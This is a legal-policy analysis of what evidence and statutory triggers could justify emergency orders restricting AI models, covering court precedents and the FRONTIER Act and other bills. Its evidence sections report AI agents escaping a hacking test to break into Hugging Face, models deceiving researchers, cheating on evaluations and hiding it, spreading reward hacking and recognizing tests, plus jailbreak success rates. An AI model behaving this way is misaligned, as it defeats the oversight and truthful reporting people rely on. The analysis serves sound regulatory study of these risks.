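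EPA's other main argument is that the standards are futile. It estimates that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would reduce warming by about 0.037°C and sea level rise by 1.4 centimeters by 2100. For comparison, it notes that measured global temperature varied by 0.14°C between 2016 and 2025.

That comparison is weak, because a lasting change in an average can matter even if individual years vary more. The futility argument would also rule out too much regulation. If 23 sources each produced about 4.3 percent of the pollution, controlling any one of them alone would achieve little, so the agency could regulate none of them. EPA has a stronger objection to relying on foreign emissions, since American vehicle standards do not bind other countries and the other sources may never follow.

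The courts have not yet decided who is right. Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program (EELP) lists challenges by 24 states, health and environmental groups, an electric transportation trade association and 18 young people. By March 20, the D.C. Circuit was handling six of the cases together, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. EPA*.

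The rescission took effect a month later, and the case has moved slowly. In April the court set deadlines for preliminary motions but not for the main briefs, according to *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026), a commentary that supports the rescission. On July 29, many of the challengers asked the court to pause the case for 30 days, objecting that EPA had replaced its futility analysis after the public had commented (Menton, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*). The challenge was still pending on November 19, according to *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026).

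Harvard EELP warns that if the courts agree that the Act gives EPA no authority to regulate greenhouse gases, future administrations could not use it to do so either. EPA also argues that Congress must speak clearly to delegate a question of such importance, a rule the Supreme Court has also applied to OSHA. If Congress used "endanger" in an AI statute, it could get broad coverage for 16 years and then lose it, even if the statute was never amended.

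The diffuse harm does not raise one of the difficulties that greenhouse gases do. Its victims are scattered, but all the losses come from one model, so correcting that model would stop the losses. The developer could not argue that an order to correct it would be futile, as it could if a dozen companies' models each caused a small part of the loss and the official acted against only one.

### Statutes that name a non-physical danger

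In three statutes, Congress covered dangers that may injure nobody by naming what officials must protect. This is clearer than leaving officials to decide whether a word like "hazard" includes a computer failure or a financial crisis.

The first, 16 U.S.C. 824o-1, dates from 2015 and concerns a "grid security emergency". The second is section 121 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that followed the financial crisis. It applies to very large banks and to other financial companies that the Federal Reserve supervises. The third, 44 U.S.C. 3553(h), lets the Secretary of Homeland Security issue emergency directives to protect federal agencies' computer systems.

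| Statute | What the official must find | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | An electronic attack, electromagnetic pulse, solar storm or physical attack, or imminent danger of one, with significant adverse effects on the reliability of critical electric infrastructure | The President identifies the emergency in writing; the Secretary of Energy may then issue orders without a hearing, for up to 15 days at a time |
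| Finance | A "grave threat" to the financial stability of the United States | The Federal Reserve Board acts with the approval of two-thirds of a council of regulators, after offering the company a hearing |
| Cybersecurity | A "known or reasonably suspected" threat, vulnerability or incident that represents a substantial threat to an agency's information security | The Secretary may direct the agency to take any lawful action to protect the system |

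The cybersecurity statute is the most useful model for latent risks. It lets the Secretary act on a reasonably suspected vulnerability before anyone exploits it. In December 2020, the Department used this power to make agencies disconnect versions of SolarWinds Orion, a network management program that intruders had compromised. Agencies had to do this even if they had found no damage on their own networks.

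The same subsection sets a stricter test for a more intrusive power. The Secretary may deploy the Department's own protective tools on another agency's systems without waiting for a directive to work only if the threat is imminent.

This wording suits the deceptive model fairly well. An official could reasonably suspect that a model with access to important servers, and a record of hiding its actions, was a substantial threat to their security. But the statute gives the government power only over its own systems, including those that contractors run for it. The government could issue a directive requiring an agency to disconnect the deceptive model, but could not make the developer do so on its own private network. Congress might reasonably demand more proof before allowing an order against a private company, which has property at stake and a right to a hearing.

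The grid statute covers harm to a service, whether or not anyone is injured, but its list of causes is narrow. An electronic attack counts only if it is a "malicious act". If a misaligned model disrupted a power company's controls while pursuing an aim nobody had given it, lawyers could argue about whether the act was malicious. A drafter who borrowed this definition for AI would need to add unintended actions by a model.

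Section 121 comes closest to a purely financial trigger, but it is also the slowest of the three. The Federal Reserve can restrict a company's products or activities, and can require it to sell assets if milder measures would be inadequate, but the company can ask for a hearing first. The company must also endanger the whole financial system. If 20 million people lost $60 each, the total of $1.2 billion would be less than 0.005 percent of what the American economy produces in a year, and it would not start a panic. Even if the statute applied to AI companies, this diffuse harm would be far too small to meet that test.

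### Adding up small losses

A dollar threshold seems to solve this problem only if the statute counts financial loss and lets the official add up losses from separate incidents. The diffuse harm would then qualify without any physical injury, because it exceeds a threshold of $1 billion by a fifth. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, the loss must come from a single incident, so the official could not use the total, and the largest single mistake may have cost one user $60.

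If one faulty update caused every error, the official could try to describe the incident more broadly, as the release of the update, and treat the millions of errors as its consequences. Similar disputes are familiar in insurance law. After the attacks of September 11, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers fought over whether two planes hitting two towers were one "occurrence" or two. About $3.5 billion depended on the answer. Juries reached different results for different insurers, partly because the insurers had agreed to different wordings.

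The faulty-update argument would not work for the invented case, because its separate mistakes may have only the model in common. An official could call the model's release the single incident, but then everything the model did would be part of it and the requirement would have no effect.

Requiring one incident makes sense because a dollar threshold would otherwise mainly measure how popular a product is. A model with 500 million users would reach $1 billion if its mistakes cost each of them $2 over its lifetime, even if it saved them far more. Many banks, airlines and software companies would also cross that threshold. Losses that customers would hardly notice shouldn't allow an official to shut down a useful product without a hearing.

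A single incident is also easier for the official to prove than millions of unrelated complaints, because it has a date, a cause that investigators can look for, and victims whose losses have a common explanation. With unrelated complaints, a developer would have little chance to contest the total before an emergency order took effect.

Ordinary consumer law can already deal with small losses spread across many people. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair practices that cause substantial injury to consumers, if consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury and benefits do not outweigh it. In *Orkin Exterminating Co. v. FTC* (1988), a federal appeals court accepted that an injury can be substantial even if each customer loses little. Orkin, a pest control company, had raised annual fees that its contracts fixed for life, collecting more than $7 million over four years. The Commission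 obtained an order against the practice through its usual proceedings, without having to call it an emergency.

That is probably the right treatment for the diffuse harm. If the losses built up evenly over a year, another month of proceedings would cost users about $100 million, or $5 each, which the developer could repay. The case for an emergency order would be stronger if the losses were growing quickly or the developer was likely to go bankrupt before paying.

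The single-incident requirement is much harder to defend when people die. Suppose a widely used model makes the same dosing error in 150 hospitals, and one patient dies in each. A statute that requires 100 deaths from a single incident might not apply, even though it would cover a chemical leak that killed 100 people in one town. The hospital deaths are just as irreversible, and the continuing danger may be greater because the model is still in use. The statute might not apply either if criminals used a model's help in ten separate attacks that killed 20 people each.

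A drafter could keep the one-event requirement for financial losses but let officials add together deaths and serious injuries that have the same cause. The dosing error would qualify if investigators could trace it to one flaw. But they may not be able to find a specific flaw behind a model's errors, so the statute would also have to say whether a repeated pattern of behavior counts as the same cause.

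## What evidence could support a finding before anyone is hurt?

When nobody has been hurt, an official has no record of a death or injury to investigate and has to prove the risk itself, using tests, company records and inference. Courts accepted this kind of proof for pollutants in the 1970s, but in 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court required an agency to show that a workplace risk was significant before regulating it.

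### How much proof courts have required

The Reserve Mining Company processed iron ore in Minnesota and dumped the waste into Lake Superior. Fibers resembling asbestos reached the drinking water of Duluth. The trial judge in *United States v. Reserve Mining Company* ordered the company to stop dumping at once. He found a serious health hazard, though he wrote that its exact scope was impossible to quantify, partly because asbestos diseases take 15 to 20 years to develop.

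In *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975), the Eighth Circuit held that a potential threat to health was grave enough for a court to act on. But the danger was neither imminent nor certain, and Reserve Mining's plant accounted for 12 percent of the nation's iron ore production, according to Resources' *Compromise on Taconite*. The court therefore upheld the injunction but changed its terms to let the plant keep running while the company arranged to dump its waste on land.

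Later studies failed to establish a serious threat from swallowing the fibers (Huch, 2024). The judges had only the evidence available in 1975, so the later studies do not make their decision wrong, but they are a good argument for the milder remedy. An official regulating AI with similarly uncertain evidence would have a better chance of defending a deadline for repairs than a halt.

The next year, in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the D.C. Circuit upheld a rule that reduced the lead in gasoline. The Clean Air Act then covered fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. A panel of the same court had overturned the rule as arbitrary, according to ELR's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975), but the full court disagreed, five to four. It held that EPA could act before harm occurred if it assessed the risk as significant. People also absorbed lead from food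 and paint, so no single study proved that lead from cars was making them ill, but the majority let EPA rely on many imperfect studies together. It also accepted that a smaller probability of harm may be enough if the harm is greater.

Congress endorsed this approach in 1977, when it adopted the "reasonably be anticipated" wording that EPA later applied to greenhouse gases. The majority also deferred heavily to EPA's reading of "will endanger", but that part of the decision is outdated because, since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges have had to decide for themselves what a statute means.

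The Benzene decision of 1980 is the main obstacle to acting on thin evidence. OSHA had cut the workplace limit for benzene, which causes leukemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. It assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe and chose the lowest level industry could feasibly reach. The Supreme Court struck down the rule. Four justices held that OSHA first had to show, with substantial evidence, that the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk. A fifth justice voted against the rule on other grounds, but courts and OSHA have since applied the four justices' test.

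In the Supreme Court's 1980 benzene case, the plurality did not demand exact figures, and it allowed cautious assumptions that had reputable scientific support. As a rough guide, it wrote that a one in a billion chance of death could not be significant, while a reasonable person might well consider one in a thousand significant.

That guide suits chemical exposure better than a catastrophic attack. Suppose the capable model created a 5 percent chance each year of an attack that killed 10,000 people (invented figures). The expected toll would be 500 deaths a year. Spread across about 340 million Americans, each person's risk of being killed over a 45-year working life would be roughly one in 15,000, which looks modest, but the chance of at least one such attack in those 45 years would be 90 percent. A drafter who wanted officials to consider the chance of an attack, as well as the risk to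 each person, would have to say so explicitly.

Despite their apparent differences, *Ethyl* and *Benzene* both require a significant risk. In *Ethyl*, EPA drew conclusions from incomplete data, whereas in *Benzene*, OSHA treated the lack of a known safe level as enough to show such a risk. AI developers often describe their models in ways that could lead an official to repeat OSHA's mistake. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra had critical hacking capabilities. That uncertainty was a sensible reason for the company to be careful, but it would not have been positive evidence of a significant risk. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that by September OpenAI had designated GPT-6 Astra as critical. An official could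 use that designation as evidence, because it is the developer's own judgment that the model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems.

*Baltimore Gas and Electric v. NRDC* (1983) helps an agency that has to rely on predictions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release nothing harmful into the environment. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the assumption, reasoning that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. The NRC had openly discussed the uncertainty and used the assumption for a limited purpose, so an agency that hid its doubts might receive less deference. Because the NRC was predicting safety, the same deference could also benefit an AI regulator that wrongly concluded a model was safe.

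### Capability evaluations

A capability evaluation shows what a model can do under the testers' conditions. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated company network that the institute built with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would have only about a one in 20 chance of succeeding in all 12.

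There is therefore little doubt that the models have the ability, but the institute had switched off their cyber safeguards. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. An official could prove that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a network like this one, but would need more evidence to prove that a member of the public could get the released version to break into a real company's network.

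*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examines whether Anthropic exaggerated the hacking ability of its model Claude Mythos Preview. It combines about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure how well a model exploits known software flaws, and finds Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months.

The evidence that Mythos was also much better at *finding* flaws was weaker. In May 2026, 21 notable organizations recorded 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, so older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

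An official who cited the May figures as proof of a dangerous new ability could face much the same criticism as the Commission did in the insulation case, where its sample came largely from homes with complaints. Epoch AI also explains that some early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos, so an order should identify the exact version that testers examined.

### Help for novices and tests of safeguards

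In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. Of the novices who had language models, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet.

This result would help a developer only a little. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial would probably have missed a doubling of the success rate. The models tested are also more than a year old. Laboratory trials take months to run and analyze, so an official will usually have to reason from an older model to a newer one. *Ethyl* allows that inference if other evidence, such as the newer model's scores on laboratory problems, supports the same conclusion. Even a clearly positive trial would not show that anyone would carry out an attack.

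Safeguard tests instead measure whether a user can get the dangerous help at all. Gray Swan reports that 2.9 percent of jailbreak attempts seeking help with biological weapons succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra, less than half the rate for Gemini 4 Neon.

A rate per attempt is hard to convert into a rate per person. In results from Gray Swan's public jailbreaking contests, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8 percent worked. If attempts were independent, about 94 percent of people who made 100 would succeed at least once. The participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, yet only 1,179, about a quarter, ever succeeded. Either a minority made most of the attempts or success depends heavily on skill, and probably both are true. If a rule described the attacker as a novice who has a month to try, an official applying it would need results from people like that, because contest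 averages could overstate or understate how often they succeed.

### Records from inside a company

Internal records can show what a model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped an internal test of hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. The company had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and had given them no direct access to the internet. It concluded that the abilities seen in tests "do apply in real-world settings".

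OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed agents using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet in late May, about six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant that activity was. OpenAI used monitors for written reasoning on many other projects but was not running them on these tests. According to OpenAI, its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

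An official who saw those records in late May would have had clear evidence of unauthorized behavior but no known damage, much as in the case of the deceptive model. The official could reasonably have suspected a threat to OpenAI's own network, but a prediction that the agents would break into another company would probably have looked speculative. It would look less speculative now, because an official with similar records could cite what happened in July.

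The incident still does not show how often such behavior would occur in ordinary use. In a later test, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. A developer would rely heavily on that figure. But if, hypothetically, the rate fell from one run in 100 to one in 10,000, a million runs would still produce about 100 cases.

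In September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not followed instructions in tests, had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

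The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI considered the model below its own standard. An official would still have to know how often the model misbehaved, in which tests, and with what access. The company's standard might also be stricter than the law's. If regulators treated every canceled release as proof of danger, developers would have a reason to cancel fewer releases or keep fewer records. Requiring the test results would be better. OpenAI, at least, should have them, because its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use.

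### Incident reports and cheating rates

User reports are plentiful but hard to interpret. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the project Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 public reports of misbehaving AI agents, and 121 of them (3.4 percent) describe severe harm. The project used a language model to sort the reports and warns that they are unverified. People also post about failures far more often than about uneventful work, so the collection shows what can go wrong but not how often.

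*Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a smaller catalogue by METR, which evaluates AI models. In 25 cases, an agent exceeded its instructions and behaved deceptively. In five of these, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents defeated the monitoring, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case. The developer of the deceptive model would cite that conclusion, but it helps the developer only if the developer runs the monitoring.

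Standardized tests supply the missing total, because the testers know how many times they ran the model. Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one example, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. These scores come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), except the one for Gemini 4 Neon, which comes from Gray Swan's own page.

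| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1 percent |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0 percent |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9 percent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8 percent |

These differences are large enough to identify an unusually unreliable model. But the score is an average over the scenarios, so it can hide a problem concentrated in a few of them. A model that cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario, and never in the other 24, would also score 0.8 percent. And cheating on a storage task does not show that a model would do something catastrophic.

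The rates may also be too low for agents that work in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94 percent did so if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. An official therefore has some reason to doubt a low rate if the developer runs agents in large teams. OpenAI's agents effectively organized themselves this way in July.

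### When a model recognizes a test

Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. This weakens good test results more than bad ones, because a model that behaves well in a test might behave worse elsewhere. If a developer runs 1,000 independent tests without finding deception, it can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate of deception is below 0.3 percent. But if the model recognized 900 of the tests and behaved well because of it, only the other 100 are informative, and the limit rises to about 3 percent.

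A bad test result keeps more of its value as evidence than a good one, although the developer can argue that the model misbehaved only because it treated the situation as an exercise. The July incident weakens that argument because some of OpenAI's agents noted in their written reasoning that they were attacking a real outside company, probably without authorization, and continued, though others refused.

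Cheating can also distort capability evaluations by making a model look more capable than it is. The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. All five models in the study tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. CyberScoop reports that the models also often failed to acknowledge the cheating. Testers therefore cannot rely on asking them. Reviewing the test records helps, but NIST, the US standards agency, cautions that its own review of agent tests may have missed some cases.

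A model's written reasoning is also becoming less dependable as evidence. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning than earlier models had, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. An official would be wise to rely mainly on records of what a model did.

### What an official could prove today

The diffuse harm is the easiest of the three cases to prove. An official could take a random sample of 2,000 users and check their payment records. If the average loss was $60 and the standard deviation $150 (an invented figure), the 95 percent interval for all 20 million users would be about $1.07 billion to $1.33 billion. That would be more than enough to show that the total was more likely than not above $1 billion, and the random sample would avoid the flaw in the insulation case.

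If someone had run a suitable trial on a recent version of the capable model, an official could prove to the same standard that novices get real help from it and that its safeguards fail at a measured rate. The public evidence would support a hacking version of this case better than the biological one, because the July incident connects test results to real systems. In both versions, the official would still have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack. *Ethyl* and Benzene allow estimates with reputable support, so the evidence could probably establish a significant risk and justify an order to strengthen the safeguards. It would be much harder to show a substantial likelihood of an attack within a few months.

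The company's logs could establish the deceptive model's concealment beyond serious dispute, but the official would have little more than a reasonable suspicion of danger. That suspicion might satisfy the wording of the federal cybersecurity statute or the standard for ordering chemical tests, but not the Benzene standard. If the model also had broad access to the company's servers, the official could cite the July break-in and argue, as the government did in *Reserve Mining*, that a potential threat is enough to justify an order limiting that access.

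## What triggers have AI laws and bills used so far?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two frontier models without a statute written for AI. It used export controls, which let it require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Members of Congress have since proposed powers designed for AI, but they disagree about what an official should have to find before using them.

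### The June export controls

Anthropic disabled its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 after an export-control order of June 12, according to The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, describes the order as an "is-informed letter", which notifies one company that it needs a license for a particular item. The Commerce Department can issue such a letter without first proposing a rule, and the requirement binds the company as soon as it has notice, so the company gets no advance warning.

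An export license formally concerns only foreign access, but U.S. export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. A company that cannot check every user's nationality may therefore have to switch its model off for Americans too.

The government's reason is unclear. Mills writes that the letter followed researchers' discovery of ways around the models' safeguards. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Department reviewed national security concerns. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the Department never explained the controls. These accounts are consistent if weak safeguards prompted the letter but no official said so publicly. In that case, the government acted against something close to the capable model.

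Export regulations typically allow an is-informed letter where there is an "unacceptable risk" that someone will put the item to a prohibited use, such as in a weapons program. "Unacceptable risk" is another old trigger, and it is loose because it is undefined and does not require the harm or the threat to be near.

*US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and that access began to return on July 1. The Department published no criteria for imposing them again. An emergency order against a railway, by contrast, must state the standards for obtaining relief. Anthropic's competitors could not learn from the June letter how strong their own safeguards had to be.

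They also had some reason to be surprised. According to Mills, President Trump had signed an executive order on June 2 that set up a voluntary framework for national security assessments and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before deployment.

### "Present or impending"

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would give the Commerce Department an emergency power with a defined trigger. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, which went to two House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

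The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can be present even if the harm is years away, and "impending" extends the power to risks that do not exist yet but soon will. For example, the Secretary could act on a model halfway through training if it seemed likely to gain a dangerous capability within weeks.

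Under this definition, "imminent" excludes almost no catastrophic risks except those a developer might create later, for instance with a model it has planned but not begun to train. Any risk that already exists is present, and therefore counts as imminent.

Elsewhere in the bill, imminence has to mean urgency. The Secretary can issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, on a preliminary determination. The developer must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless "the imminence of the catastrophic risk" rules that out. A risk can be present for years and still leave time to give notice, so the definition does not help the Secretary decide when to skip it. The bill also requires developers to tell law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering an incident that poses an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", but does not define "imminent" there.

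The order must describe the "acts, practices, or circumstances" that create the risk, so the danger lies in what the developer does with the model rather than in the weights alone. The Secretary could restrict the model only for certain users or purposes, or only while particular safeguards are missing. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs.

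The Secretary's finding does not depend on the model's benefits, but another part of the bill takes them into account. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire a licensed outside verifier. The verifier considers whether the safeguards are good enough for the model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the safeguards fall short and this poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

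Suppose a verifier accepted the earlier invented figures for the capable model, with benefits of $2 billion a year and an expected loss of $500 million. The verifier would have no duty to refer the model, but the Secretary could still restrict it. The 2016 chemical law similarly separates the two questions.

### What makes a risk "catastrophic"?

Most of the limits on the Secretary come from the definition of "catastrophic risk". The term means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a model will "materially contribute" to a specified harm. The bill sets no minimum probability, so a regulator might consider a 1 percent yearly chance of disaster material while a developer considers it remote.

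The phrase "materially contribute" helps the government because the model need not be the main cause. A capable model could still fall within the definition even if the harm depended on a criminal's later choice. The definition also covers storing a model, so an official could act over badly protected weights even if the model had no users.

The specified harm is either more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion. It must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

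- It gives help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or a user.

Property can be intangible. If a model drained $1.2 billion from bank accounts, or destroyed customer records worth that much, the loss could count even without physical damage or injury. A fall in the victims' share prices would not count, because the bill excludes lost equity value. Officials would still need to value the data, which could be difficult for records such as a hospital's patient files.

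The list of pathways excludes more harms than the money threshold does. The bill would not cover the diffuse harm even if its losses were added up, because ordinary mistakes are not on the list. The definition also would not clearly cover a model that killed 60 patients in one night through an innocent dosing error. That would be a single incident with enough deaths to meet the threshold, but it would not involve a weapon, a crime or an escape from control.

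The capable model fits the first pathway if its help is "not publicly available". A trial comparing novices who have the model with novices who have only the internet roughly tests this. The bill separately excludes information available in a substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer could cite a textbook under that exclusion but not a rival's chatbot.

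However, the words about other models appear only in the exclusion. A developer could still argue that help is "publicly available" once a rival's model gives it to anyone who asks. If a court accepted that argument, the least careful company would make it harder to restrict the others.

### Why deception is reportable but not enough for an order

Under the bill, a "critical safety incident" includes a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer must report the incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it occurred. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count. That exception probably would not have covered OpenAI's agents in July, because the company was testing their ability to hack, not trying to provoke deception.

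Even with the report, the Secretary could issue an order only after finding a catastrophic risk, meaning that a single incident could cause harm above the required thresholds. Evading the developer's control is one of the pathways to such a risk, but it counts only if it could lead to harm on that scale.

A risk can also increase materially without becoming a material risk. Suppose a model's deception showed that the chance of disaster was one in 50,000 instead of one in 100,000. The developer might have to report a material increase, but the Secretary might be unable to call the risk material.

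The deceptive model may not even meet the reporting standard. The developer could argue that the episode demonstrated no catastrophic risk, since nobody knows what the model's concealment might lead to. A cautious company might still report it as "loss of control", which the bill lists as a separate reportable incident but does not define.

If the developer is large enough to need a verifier, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could also require a fresh outside assessment after a critical safety incident. Like the notice in mining law, this would start an investigation without stopping work. Large developers would have to send the Under Secretary summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months.

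In August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language about containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). A containment rule could apply to a model's escape before anyone could connect the escape to a billion dollars of damage.

### Representative Trahan's revision

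Representative Lori Trahan has since introduced a revised FRONTIER Act. The main reported changes concern state law and political support, not the finding the Secretary must make. The July text would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revision does not override stronger state laws. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, is not formally on the new bill, although Trahan has said they are still talking.

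According to Hashim and colleagues, the revision still contains a power to block dangerous models but no binding federal safety standards. A developer would therefore have no such standard to rely on when arguing that its model was safe enough.

### The other proposals

The other proposals differ in both their wording and who makes the decision. The table includes the June controls, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act for contrast.

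| Measure | Who can restrict a model | What allows the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 export controls | Commerce Department | No published finding |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Secretary of Commerce | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Secretary of Homeland Security | A system that can cause catastrophic harm, in certain emergencies |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | A detailed case that the model poses a risk, considered along with the harm an order would do |
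| SAFE AI Act, December 2026 draft | Secretary of Commerce | A model that seems unacceptably dangerous, as reported |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | The government, by refusing approval | The developer needs approval before release |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Nobody, under this law | None; developers must publish and report |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | European Commission | A restriction that is "necessary and appropriate" |

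The AI Kill Switch Act may have the broadest trigger of the American bills. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* similarly refers to systems "deemed capable" of such harm.

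Under that wording, the capable model would qualify without any estimate of how many people might misuse it. A model with excellent safeguards might also qualify, because safeguards make harm less likely but don't necessarily change what the model *can* do.

But Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the power as available only "in certain emergency situations", which could narrow it greatly. If an emergency meant that the developer had lost control, the capable model would not qualify, because its developer can turn it off at any time. The deceptive model would be harder to classify, because staff can still shut it down but may not know what it is doing.

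The bill would also require developers to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The same requirement would be useful with any other trigger, since an order to halt a model is useless if the company cannot carry it out.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would leave the decision to a judge. The Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any outside evaluator's findings. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. It would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public.

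Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model unrestricted. This criticism may be slightly overstated, because the Department could not win without proving that the model posed a risk. But a judge who is explicitly told to consider lost benefits, and told nothing about lives saved, might still require more certainty before restricting a useful model.

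Hashim adds that the draft, unlike the July FRONTIER Act, would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Hashim does consider the draft's provisions on containment failures and automated AI research improvements. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

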